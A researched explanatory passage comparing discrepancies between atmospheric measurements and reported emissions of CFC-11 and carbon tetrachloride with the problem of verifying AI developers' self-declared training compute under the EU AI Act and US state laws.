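Ending the rise early still prevented most of the possible damage. If continued production had kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average, they would have added 300 ppt of chlorine to the atmosphere by 2100. If the fall in emissions lasts, the illegal production should add less than 60 ppt, or less than 2.5 per cent of the chlorine from other gases. The treaty's scientific panel plans to release the next full review of the evidence, the 2026 edition of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, at the end of the year.

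### Did the discovery cause the fall?

The order of events suggests that exposing the emissions helped reduce them. The global finding appeared in May 2018, campaigners published their interviews with foam makers in July, and Chinese inspectors were at work before the end of the year. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres began to shrink around the middle of 2018, and global emissions dropped by a quarter in 2019. "We raised a red flag," Montzka told Inside Climate News in *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*.

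Other evidence suggests that the decline in eastern China had already begun. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can escape when a plant makes CFC-11, fell in the region one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. NOAA infers from this that production declined during 2017 and 2018. Publication in May 2018 could not have caused a decline that started in 2017, though earlier enforcement might have. Krummel and colleagues wrote in May 2019 that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants over the previous several years.

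Montzka and colleagues conclude that the fall probably resulted from stronger enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere. They could rule out the COVID-19 pandemic as a cause, because emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019 and economic activity dropped only from late January 2020. Economic causes are harder to rule out. For instance, a shortage of HCFC-141b had given foam makers a motive to return to CFC-11, and a cheaper substitute could have removed that motive. How much of the fall was due to the publicity or the inspections is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

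The global measurements rule out the possibility that Chinese producers only moved their business to a country without a nearby station. In that case, the emissions detected at Gosan would have fallen while the global total stayed the same. In 2019 the global total fell too, and by more than the fall in eastern China. Some production may have moved in 2018, when emissions from eastern China were already between their 2014–2017 and 2019 levels while the global total had hardly changed, but the uncertainties are too large to tell.

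The air measurements were also most useful to enforcement here. Inspectors can report how many plants they have closed, but that count leaves out any plants they have not found. The concentration of CFC-11 responds to emissions from all plants, including undiscovered ones, so other governments could use it to check the result without relying on China's account.

### The sources nobody located

By the central estimates, eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise and about 60 per cent (±30 percentage points) of the fall, so about 7 Gg of the yearly decrease came from elsewhere. NOAA attributes the failure to identify these other sources to "gaps in global observation capabilities". AGAGE's other stations had detected no increase in emissions nearby, so the rest may have come from parts of China or the many countries where nobody takes frequent measurements near possible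 sources.

The added bank is equally hard to locate. The regional team estimated that eastern China's bank was 75 Gg larger in 2019 than before the rise, with a range of 46 to 112 Gg. Nearly all the new foam could be in eastern China if the low end of the global range is right, but at the high end, more than 600 Gg of additional CFC-11 would be in buildings and products elsewhere, and governments that wanted to recover it would not know where to look.

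The global emission figures are based on only 13 remote sites, but tracing a source requires stations much closer to it, and some continents have hardly any. Scientists could therefore see a rise of several gigagrams a year in the global total but have no good way to trace it if it came from an unmonitored region.

The existing network depends on a few national funders. As of 2021, NASA supported AGAGE through grants to two American universities, and the British government paid for observations at Mace Head in Ireland. Australian public agencies and an industry refrigerant-recovery scheme largely paid for the station at Cape Grim in Tasmania. South Korea's research foundation supported scientists working with the Gosan data, and Japan's environment ministry paid part of the cost of Hateruma. Rich countries set up these stations mostly where they had territory or partners, so coverage reflects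 research budgets more than the location of the chemical industry. Losing one or two funders could also end a record that scientists need for comparison with earlier years. Without the Gosan and Hateruma measurements from 2008–2012, for example, the high readings after 2013 would have been much weaker evidence of an increase.

### Slow progress on new stations

The parties have discussed the gaps since 2019. The Ozone Secretariat's *Global and regional atmospheric monitoring of controlled substances* lists six decisions on the subject up to 2025. In the 2024 decision, *Decision XXXVI/1*, governments took note of a recommendation from ozone researchers to improve monitoring in "under-sampled regions". The American environmental group NRDC reported at the time that several regions had no stations and that the parties had allocated $400,000 to a first round of work on possible sites.

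A year later, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1* provided another $100,000 for 2026. The Secretariat was to continue evaluating sites, with the voluntary participation of the countries concerned, and prepare possible next steps towards monitoring there. Neither this sum nor the earlier one was meant to build and run a network. The parties also asked the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty, to take the cost of stations into account when considering funding for pilot projects.

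A working group discussed possible pilot sites in July 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations. The full meeting of the parties, held in Kigali from 2 to 7 November, ended without a decision on monitoring, the Ozone Secretariat reports. This was seven years after the parties first asked where the gaps in monitoring were. Delegates acknowledged the importance of the issue but could not agree on matters such as the operational arrangements for countries that might host a station. The discussions also covered governance, funding, data sharing and liability.

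These questions are difficult because a station can produce evidence against its host. A government that accepts one may have its emissions estimated from the data, while a neighbour that refuses avoids some of that scrutiny. Money may also be an obstacle. The parties agreed on 695 million dollars for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, including 335 million carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat reported in July that TEAP's estimates of the requirement ranged from 1.2 to 1.7 billion. Pilot stations would have to compete for money with the fund's main work of helping countries replace controlled chemicals.

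The parties meeting in Kigali also failed to agree on stronger licensing systems and measures against illegal trade, and they postponed further discussion to 2027. They did adopt a decision on another mismatch between reported emissions and atmospheric measurements, this time for HFC-23, the only substance whose emissions governments must report. In 2024 the parties had noted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3* that concentrations of HFC-23 were still "substantially higher" than their reports implied, and the discrepancy remained two years later. The new decision asks the scientific panel for more analysis and encourages governments to voluntarily share emission estimates based on measurements.

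## Why carbon tetrachloride emissions exceeded the reports

Unreported production best explained the rise in CFC-11 emissions, but air measurements and national reports can disagree even when no government has reported falsely. The 2014 ozone assessment, a scientific review for the treaty's parties, used air measurements to estimate carbon tetrachloride emissions of 57 Gg a year, with a range of 40 to 74. Governments' reported figures implied only 1 to 4 Gg. In 2015, Liang and colleagues brought atmospheric scientists and industry experts together to explain the gap. They attributed much of it to an assumed lifetime for the gas that was too short, which inflated the estimate, and to factory emissions that governments don't have to report.

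### A mismatch since 1999

In 1999, scientists assumed that carbon tetrachloride had an atmospheric lifetime of 35 years. Even with that lifetime, an emissions estimate based on industry data was about 17 per cent too low to explain the concentrations in the air. The next assessment shortened the lifetime to 26 years because of new evidence that the ocean absorbs the gas. With a shorter lifetime, emissions must be higher to maintain the same concentration, so TEAP's estimate of 41 Gg for 1996 was only about half of the emissions needed to explain the air measurements. For 2005–2008, estimated emissions were 40 to 80 Gg a year based on air measurements, but only 0 to 30 Gg a year based on reported figures.

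The estimates based on reports also jumped from year to year, while those based on air measurements changed slowly. The jumps probably came from the accounting, since an error in the gas's assumed atmospheric lifetime would shift every year's estimate by a similar amount. Reported output was 150 to 205 Gg a year, so a 5 per cent error in one large entry can change the report-based estimate by up to 10 Gg.

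### How the lifetime affects the estimate

The mass-balance equation for CFC-11 also works for carbon tetrachloride. One ppt of carbon tetrachloride weighs about 27.2 Gg, so a concentration of 83 ppt, roughly the level in early 2014, means a burden of 2,260 Gg. The burden was shrinking by about 1.25 per cent, or 28 Gg, a year. Emissions equal the amount destroyed minus this decline:

with a lifetime of 26 years: 2,260 ÷ 26 − 28 = 59 Gg a year

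with a lifetime of 33 years: 2,260 ÷ 33 − 28 = 40 Gg a year

Assuming a lifetime seven years longer therefore lowers the estimate by 19 Gg a year, although actual emissions are unchanged. The same air measurements would imply emissions of 17 Gg a year with the 50-year lifetime that scientists assumed in 1986, and 85 Gg a year with the 20-year lifetime that some soil measurements suggested in 2003.

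Most of the error in the lifetime cancelled out in the estimate of the rise in CFC-11, but it does not cancel out for carbon tetrachloride, because that dispute is about the level of emissions. Even so, every plausible lifetime implies some emissions. Without any, the concentration would fall by 1.25 per cent a year only if the lifetime were 80 years, and Liang and colleagues put its upper limit at 41.

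### What changed the lifetime

Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys most carbon tetrachloride, but the ocean and soil also remove some. Researchers give each process its own lifetime, meaning how long the gas would last if nothing else removed it. The loss rates add up:

1/total lifetime = 1/stratospheric lifetime + 1/ocean lifetime + 1/soil lifetime

The table applies the lifetimes from the 2014 assessment and from Liang and colleagues to the burden of 2,260 Gg.

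| | Lifetime in 2014 (years) | Gg a year | Lifetime in 2016 (years) | Gg a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed in the stratosphere | 44 | 51 | 44 | 51 |
| Removed by the ocean | 94 | 24 | 210 | 11 |
| Removed by soil | 195 | 12 | 375 | 6 |
| All losses | 26 | 87 | 33 | 68 |
| Yearly fall in burden | | 28 | | 28 |
| Emissions needed to explain the fall | | 59 | | 40 |

The ocean accounts for more than two thirds of the change. Researchers estimate how much gas the ocean absorbs by comparing the amount dissolved in surface water with the amount in the air above. If the water holds less than it would in balance with the air, gas is entering the ocean. The rate depends on the size of this shortfall and on how quickly gases cross the surface at a given wind speed.

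The new estimate used four times as many observations as the old one and covered all seasons and almost all major ocean basins. The average shortfall was 15 to 20 per cent smaller. Wind speeds in a newer dataset were also about 5 per cent lower. The largest change came from the formula for gas exchange. Scientists calibrate this formula with radioactive carbon from nuclear weapons tests, because the amount that has entered the ocean shows how fast gases cross the surface. A revised count of this carbon reduced the calculated uptake of carbon tetrachloride by 45 or 58 per cent, depending on the version of the formula. Much of the apparent excess in emissions had therefore depended on the earlier count of radioactive carbon.

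Bacteria appear to cause most of the breakdown of carbon tetrachloride in soil. More field measurements and a better classification of the world's land cover nearly doubled the estimated lifetime of the gas with respect to soil loss.

The estimated stratospheric lifetime of carbon tetrachloride stayed at 44 years, with a wide range of 36 to 58 years. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast air rises through the layer between 18 and 26 kilometres, where sunlight breaks the gas apart. Lifetimes in seven models ranged from 42 to 54 years and were longer in the models with slower circulation.

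The total lifetime of 33 years also has a range, from 28 to 41 years. The hand calculation gives emissions of 52 Gg a year for the shortest lifetime and 27 Gg for the longest. Liang and colleagues published an estimate of 40 Gg a year, with a range of 25 to 55. They also ran a three-dimensional model with emissions of 39 Gg a year and varied each loss within its margin of error. Varying ocean uptake changed the simulated concentrations most. They judged that errors in the losses could explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it.

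### Emissions missing from the reports

The bottom-up estimate was too low for a different reason. It counted leaks from using carbon tetrachloride but not leaks from the plants where it forms. Most of these are chloromethane plants, which add chlorine to methyl chloride to make dichloromethane and chloroform. Some molecules take up one chlorine atom too many and become carbon tetrachloride. Operators cannot reduce this by-product below about 4 per cent of the output.

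David Sherry, of the consultancy Nolan Sherry & Associates, compiled an inventory of these plants for Liang and colleagues. In 2014, the world's 35 chloromethane plants generated 164 Gg of carbon tetrachloride. Plants that make perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, added 39 Gg. Sherry estimated that 13 Gg escaped during production, all of it from chloromethane plants. China accounted for half, followed by Europe and India.

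This estimate is less certain than the count of plants. It assumes that about 0.5 per cent of chloromethane output escapes as carbon tetrachloride, which Sherry based on discussions with producers over many years. Later field measurements at Chinese plants gave emissions of 2.2 ± 1.6 Gg for 2019, compared with the inventory's 6.5 Gg for 2014. The plants may have become cleaner between those years, particularly because inspectors were watching them more closely after the CFC-11 findings, but the inventory may also have been too high.

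It is unclear whether these emissions qualify as the "insignificant quantities" that the treaty excludes. A worldwide total of 13 Gg is more than four times what the reported figures implied for all sources together, but it averages less than 0.4 Gg per plant.

Leaks during the use of carbon tetrachloride came to only 2 Gg in the inventory. More than half of this came from making a pesticide ingredient, mostly in India, where trucks carry carbon tetrachloride from the plants that produce it to the plants that use it. Some can escape during each transfer and from each storage tank.

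Liang and colleagues added as much as 10 Gg for other sources. Carbon tetrachloride from past use as a solvent, dry-cleaning fluid and grain fumigant still evaporates from landfills and old factory sites. It can also form wherever chlorine meets organic material, as in chlorine factories, paper bleaching and water disinfection.

The figure for these other sources is extrapolated from Australia alone. Paul Fraser's team used air measurements to estimate that Australia emitted 0.11 ± 0.04 Gg a year. The team assumed that Australia accounts for 1 to 2 per cent of the world's emissions from such sources, based on its share of global emissions of other industrial gases, which gives a global total of about 5 to 11 Gg. An earlier calculation assumed 0.5 to 1.5 per cent and arrived at 10 to 30 Gg, so the result depends heavily on an assumption that nobody has tested for carbon tetrachloride.

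### How much of the gap remained

By 2016 there were several estimates on each side. The three top-down estimates use different features of the air measurements.

| Basis of the estimate | Emissions (Gg a year) |
|---|---|
| *Top-down* | |
| Global trend, with a lifetime of 33 years | 40 (25 to 55) |
| Difference between the hemispheres | 30 (25 to 35) |
| Sum of four regions with measurements | 21 (14 to 28) |
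| *Bottom-up* | |
| Figures reported under the treaty | 3 (0 to 8) |
| Industry inventory | 15 |
| Industry inventory, old sites and chlorine | up to 25 |

The hemispheric estimate is useful because it does not depend on the total lifetime. In 2010–2014, the north had on average 1.2 ± 0.5 ppt more carbon tetrachloride than the south, which requires continuing emissions in the north. The published margin of error of 5 Gg looks too small. In a simple two-box calculation with the researchers' exchange time, an error of 0.5 ppt corresponds to about 10 Gg a year, though some of the 0.5 ppt may be year-to-year scatter that averaging reduces.

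The regional estimate does not depend on the lifetime either, but it covers only eastern Asia, the United States, western Europe and Australia. Liang and colleagues estimated that Russia, India and other regions without enough measurements added about 5 Gg, bringing the total to about 26 Gg.

The two global estimates, 40 and 30 Gg, averaged 35 ± 16 Gg. The inventory plus half of the possible 10 Gg from other sources gave 20 ± 5 Gg. Of the original 54 Gg gap, lower estimates from the air measurements account for 22 Gg (the drop from 57 to 35) and newly counted sources for 17 Gg (the increase from 3 to 20). The remaining 15 Gg had no explanation.

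This remainder could be anywhere from 0 to 32 Gg, so it might not exist. The regional total of 26 Gg nearly matches the upper bottom-up figure of 25 Gg, which suggests that the remainder is small. But the regional total includes a guess for places with few measurements. The estimate from the global trend covers every source, but it depends on carbon tetrachloride's atmospheric lifetime.

Natural sources can explain only a small part of the gap. Air from old polar snow, dating from about 1863, contained 3 to 4 ppt of carbon tetrachloride. Maintaining that concentration would require natural emissions of no more than 3 to 4 Gg a year.

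### Where the measurements exceeded the inventory

Regional figures show where the inventory may have missed emissions. The estimate for India comes from *Update on Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODSs) and Other Gases of Interest* (Laube, Tegtmeier and colleagues, 2022), a chapter of the 2022 ozone assessment. The other figures are from Liang and colleagues.

| Region | From air measurements (Gg a year) | Industry inventory for 2014 (Gg) |
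|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 15 (10 to 22) | 8.1 |
| United States | 4 (2 to 6.5) | 1.6 (North America) |
| Western Europe | 2.3 ± 0.8 | 2.0 (Europe) |
| India | 2.3 (1.5 to 3.4), north and centre only | 2.8 (whole country) |

Measured emissions agree well with the inventory for Europe and India, although the Indian measurements come from flights in two summer months and leave out the south. For eastern Asia and the United States, measured emissions are about twice the inventory's figures or more. The years also differ, so the comparison is rough.

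The American estimate comes from a 2016 study by Lei Hu's team, which used frequent flask samples from towers and aircraft across the country. Emissions were distributed much like the plants that make chlorine from salt, but were much larger than those reported from chlorine production and processing. The team could not tell which plants were responsible, because chloromethane plants and other chemical factories are in similar places. Emissions did follow industry more closely than population, which counts against household bleach as a major American source, since people use it wherever they live.

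China's emissions have been harder to estimate. *Toward resolving the budget discrepancy of ozone-depleting carbon tetrachloride (CCl4)* (2018) puts them at 23.6 ± 7.1 Gg a year for 2011–2015. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone‐Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*, by Lunt, Park and colleagues, estimates 13 Gg a year for 2009–2016, with a range of 7 to 19. Both teams relied largely on measurements from Gosan, so their models and assumptions probably account for most of the difference. Both central estimates are well above the 7.3 Gg that the inventory assigned to China.

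Some of these emissions probably came from illegal CFC-11 production. Carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China rose after 2013, reached 11.3 ± 1.9 Gg in 2016 and fell to 6.3 ± 1.1 Gg in 2019. Laube and colleagues consider a link to CFC-11 likely. The 5 Gg fall roughly measures how much illegal production added to the region's emissions. It is a small part of the original gap, which scientists had noticed more than a decade before CFC-11 emissions rose.

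Carbon tetrachloride emissions continued after CFC-11 production stopped. Measurements at the two sites in Zhejiang put eastern China's emissions at 7.6 ± 1.7 Gg a year in 2021–2022. For 2021, China had reported consuming only 0.12 Gg in uses that release the gas. The same researchers took 456 exhaust samples from factories in 17 industries and found the highest concentrations at makers of general machinery, whose exhaust contained on average about 70 times as much carbon tetrachloride as clean air.

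No inventory had listed machinery makers as a source. The gas might be a legal impurity in a solvent such as chloroform, or a factory might be illegally using carbon tetrachloride itself. Either could explain the concentrations. The concentrations alone are also not enough to calculate how much each industry emits, because that depends on how much air leaves the factory.

### The gap since 2016

Laube and colleagues estimate global emissions at 43 ± 15 Gg in 2016 and 44 ± 14 Gg in 2020, slightly more than the 2016 report's 40 Gg. The increase again comes mainly from a shorter estimate of the ocean lifetime. After the 2015 workshop, researchers revised it from 210 to 183 years, and Parvadha Suntharalingam's team later reduced it to 124. The last revision alone adds 5 to 7 Gg a year to the emissions estimate.

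The equation confirms the size of the effect. With an ocean lifetime of 124 years and the 2016 values for the stratosphere and soil, the total lifetime is about 30 years. In 2020 the atmosphere held about 77 ppt of carbon tetrachloride, or 2,090 Gg, and the concentration was falling by about 1 ppt a year. These figures imply emissions of about 43 Gg a year, compared with about 37 Gg if the lifetime were 33 years. The revised lifetime, not governments' reports, had reopened part of the gap that scientists closed in 2016.

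The bottom-up estimate has also risen, to about 26 Gg for 2019, with a range of 13 to 40. It is still 17 Gg below the top-down figure, but the two ranges now overlap. The hemispheric difference has become less helpful for deciding between them because the NOAA and AGAGE networks have disagreed more about its size since about 2018.

More recent work has focused on feedstock leaks. When governments exempted feedstock from the treaty's limits, they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of production would escape and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical loss for ozone-depleting substances at 3.6 per cent. A trade press report on the paper, *Study Finds Leakage of CCl4 Used as HFO Feedstock*, gives 4.3 per cent for carbon tetrachloride.

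Producers made 353 Gg of carbon tetrachloride in 2024. A loss of 0.5 per cent would be less than 2 Gg, while a loss of 4.3 per cent would be about 15 Gg, or about a third of the emissions that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. The loss rate depends heavily on which leaks it includes. In the 2014 inventory, losses during use were only 1 per cent of the 203 Gg produced, but adding the leaks from chloromethane plants brings the total to 7 per cent.

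Production has also grown instead of declining. Reported feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Carbon tetrachloride use grew partly because it is used to make HFCs and hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer group of refrigerants that warm the climate much less. In car air-conditioning, one HFO is replacing a refrigerant made without carbon tetrachloride. This switch helps the climate but can increase carbon tetrachloride leaks.

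Reimann and colleagues calculate that if losses continue at the present rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover 7 years later (range 6 to 11) than it would with losses of 0.5 per cent. This delay would occur even if every government complied with the treaty and reported its production accurately.

### Other gases with no declared source

Other controlled chemicals besides carbon tetrachloride also have emissions that are missing from the reports. Laube and colleagues found that five less common CFCs (CFC-13, CFC-112a, CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115) increased in the atmosphere between 2016 and 2020, a decade after the global phase-out. Together they contributed 17.2 ppt of chlorine in 2020, up from 16.0 ppt. That is only about 0.5 per cent of the chlorine in the lower atmosphere, but emissions must have exceeded losses for the total to rise.

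Some of the gas comes from eastern China, but Laube and colleagues describe the main processes responsible as unknown. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chemical Nightmare* says the 2022 assessment attributed these emissions to feedstocks and by-products. This is reasonable to suspect, because manufacturers can form one CFC while making another chemical, but the chapter on the measurements does not establish it.

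The evidence is better for three other chemicals, HCFC-133a, HCFC-31 and HCFC-132b. Factories emitted about 2 Gg of the first in 2020 and about 1 Gg each of the other two. None has a known use as a product, so they probably escape while factories are making something else. Almost all of the HCFC-132b and HCFC-133a comes from eastern Asia, and since 2016 most of it has come from eastern China. Without air measurements, scientists might not have known that HCFC-132b was in the atmosphere.

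### How to tell the causes apart

A gap between outside measurements and reports can come from an error in the outside estimate, emissions that nobody has to report, or false reports. All three probably contributed to the carbon tetrachloride gap, in very different amounts.

The best test for an error in the outside estimate is a second method that does not share its weakest assumption. Estimates from the hemispheric difference and the regional totals do not depend on the total lifetime, and both were lower than the estimate from the global trend. This was a reason to doubt the trend-based figure, but not proof that it was wrong. A wrong lifetime cannot explain pollution peaks of 30 to 40 ppt above the background, like those at Gosan, which require a nearby source whatever the global total is.

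Emissions outside the reporting rules are harder to identify, because the reported total can be too low even when every government's figures are correct. These emissions should come from places with factories that emit the gas, and continue as long as those factories operate. Carbon tetrachloride largely fits this pattern. CFC-11 emissions in eastern China, by contrast, rose within a few years and fell again after enforcement increased. Neither pattern proves whether emissions fell outside the rules, since a legal plant can close and an illegal one can run steadily for decades. Proving that requires measuring emissions at the factory or examining its records.

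Government reports can also agree with industry data and still omit production, because both depend largely on what producers disclose. The inventory listed 203 Gg of carbon tetrachloride for 2014, close to the 200 Gg that governments had reported for 2013, and legal uses and incineration accounted for all of it. Liang and colleagues reasonably concluded that the reports were probably accurate, though incomplete as a guide to emissions. But TEAP later estimated that illegal CFC-11 producers had needed 45 to 120 Gg of carbon tetrachloride a year during the same period. If TEAP was right, both sets of figures omitted a supply equal to at least a fifth, and possibly more than half, of the recorded world total.

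## What AI developers declare, and who can check it

AI developers, like governments under the Montreal Protocol, calculate the figures that regulators judge them by. The European Union applies its strictest rules to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and each developer estimates how much its own models used. The definition of training compute has exclusions, as the treaty's definition of production does, so a developer can follow the rules and still declare less computation than went into a model.

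### What training compute measures

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer changes them step by step until the model predicts its training text well. Each step consists of simple arithmetic, and a single addition or multiplication is called a floating-point operation (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations, whereas chip makers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

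The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate it. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

The other starts from the model, and works for many text models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to calculate how the parameters should change.

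Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes in its examples that chips run at half their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 35 days to train the model, and the first formula gives the same total.

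Regulators count operations because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Erben, Negele and colleagues list further reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and using more of it costs more, so a threshold mainly affects companies with large budgets. A company that rents out chips might also be able to confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's model.

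The link between compute and ability has weakened, however. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, and some newer models do much of their computation after training, while answering questions. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

### The thresholds and the declared figure

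The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the same threshold in the text of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches.

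Two American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ training operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act includes later fine-tuning in that count. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The model in the example would come under the European rules but neither state law.

In Europe, developers must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. Once they know that the model will pass the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission lets them choose their method, provided that the estimate is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent. They give the figure to two significant digits and describe how they arrived at it.

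The margin is 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the true value was 1.3 × 10²⁵, a developer could honestly estimate 1.0 × 10²⁵, which is not above the threshold. For a true value of 1.5 × 10²⁵, the lowest estimate allowed is about 1.15 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

Developers must also document energy use, but this figure is not always an independent check on the declared compute. Under Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer that does not know the energy consumption may base it on the compute. If a developer reports half its actual compute and calculates the energy from that, the two entries will agree, and only a meter reading or an electricity bill would expose the error.

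Few outsiders see these documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers provide them to the authorities on request. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk, and that classification depends largely on the same compute figure. The article also allows the Commission to set measurement methods that would make compute and energy figures "comparable and verifiable". An internal Commission note, described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed energy reporting among the tasks to set aside that year.

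The same note listed a review of the compute threshold, which dates from 2023, as a priority. In April, Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Raising the threshold would leave fewer declarations to check, but the figures would still come from the developers.

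### One training effort declared as two

Now suppose the developer splits its 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP effort into two runs of 0.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP and treats each as a separate model. Each run is below the threshold, so the developer notifies nobody. Whether this breaks the rules depends on how the two runs are connected. The table applies the Commission's guidelines to the model produced by the second run.

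| Connection between the runs | Compute the developer should count (10²⁵ FLOP) | Is a figure of 0.75 correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The second run continues from the parameters of the first | 1.5 | No |
| The developer trains two models separately and merges their parameters | 1.5 | No |
| The second model learns from text that the first one generated | 0.75, including the generation of that text | Yes |
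| The two models have nothing to do with each other | 0.75 | Yes |

If the second run continues from the first, the developer has reported a false number. The European Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model, and it counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds on. Giving the second run to another company would do little to avoid the rules. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute generally becomes responsible for the result, and the second company would use as much compute as the first. But it might have to trust the first company's figure.

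Training a model on another model's output is called distillation. A developer that does this can report a true number under a favourable definition, because the guidelines let it leave out the compute that trained the first model, the parent. It must count the generation of any training text that is not publicly accessible, including text it discards, but this can take little compute. If the parent has 100 billion parameters and generates 10 trillion tokens, generation takes about 0.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves 0.55 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the second run's total for training.

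The exclusion has no upper limit. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent model and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model's compute figure would omit all of the parent's training. Since the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, a parent model kept in-house might never appear in a declaration.

This reading is open to dispute. The same guidelines name distillation as a technique that makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its size, test results or number of users.

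Declaring a false number resembles the secret production of CFC-11, and using a favourable definition resembles the carbon tetrachloride leaks that nobody had to report. In either case, an outside estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be twice the declared 0.75 × 10²⁵. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need to know what the second run started from, which requires records or testimony from inside the company.

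### Five tests for an outside signal

The CFC-11 investigation suggests five questions to ask of any signal that might be used to check a declaration.

| Question | CFC-11 in the air | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activity unavoidably produce the signal? | Yes, although most of the gas can stay in the foam | Chips always use electricity and give off heat |
| Can others observe it without the declarer's consent? | Yes, from Hawaii and South Korea | They can see buildings, but not the calculations inside |
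| Does it convert to the declared quantity with a known error? | Fairly well for emissions, poorly for production | The result would have to be in FLOP, and for one model |
| Can observers locate the source? | To within a few provinces, if a station is near | Buildings stay in one place, but one run can use several |
| Can they exclude innocent explanations? | Largely, after years of work on winds and old foam | The same chips also answer customers' questions |

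The wide range of estimates for CFC-11 production mattered little, because reported production was close to zero and any large amount was suspicious. A compute threshold requires more precision, because activity below it is legal. If an outside method is accurate to within a factor of two, an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with anything from 0.75 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵, so it could not show whether the developer had passed a threshold of 10²⁵. The estimate would still be enough to challenge a declaration of 0.1 × 10²⁵.

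Innocent explanations for a gap between measured and declared totals are a greater problem for compute than they were for CFC-11. The European Commission does not count failed experiments, safety testing or the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers, so an honest developer's chips will do more computation than it declares. Work for customers widens the gap. A high total for a data centre would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not identify an undeclared training run.

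### Checks with and without permission

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues sort ten possible checks by the cooperation each requires. They assume that one state is trying to hide data centres or forbidden training runs from other states.

| What the checking state needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| No permission from the suspected state | Satellite and heat images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records, whistleblowers |
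| Access | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Agreed rules for hardware | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden use |

Satellite images are the closest equivalent to air samples, because a state can take them from outside the country it suspects. Other methods in the first group are less independent than the group's label suggests. To monitor energy use secretly, a state would have to obtain electricity-grid data by espionage or install its own measuring devices. Customs data come from forms that importers and exporters fill in, so they have the same weakness as the trade reports for ozone-depleting chemicals.

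Wasil and colleagues also describe how a state could evade each method. It could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, put a data centre inside a power plant, buy chips through shell companies or use older chips that attract less attention. It could also spread the work over several small sites. They suggest combining methods so that one can detect what another misses, but did not test how well any combination would work.

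Most methods that need no permission detect equipment, but the declaration covers how the equipment was used. Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, but Wasil and colleagues think they would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Inspectors at the developer's offices could interview staff and read training records and code, which would give them a better chance of finding out that one run had continued from another. The state or company would have to let them in.

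Whistleblowers are the exception, because they need no permission from the suspected state and may know exactly what a run was for. If a developer split a training run in two, an engineer who loaded the first run's parameters into the second could reveal the split without measuring anything. Staff at Chinese foam companies unwittingly gave EIA similar evidence about CFC-11.

Wasil and colleagues suggest secure reporting channels, legal protection and financial rewards for whistleblowers. Their model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties resulting from their reports. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received 83 million dollars after the bank settled for 415 million.

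Their example comes from a country that protects whistleblowers. A government hiding its own project could keep the team small, cut off its communications and punish anyone who talked. Regular interviews would make it harder to silence staff, but foreign interviewers would need access to them. A lack of reports is also weak evidence of compliance, since staff may have been too afraid to speak.

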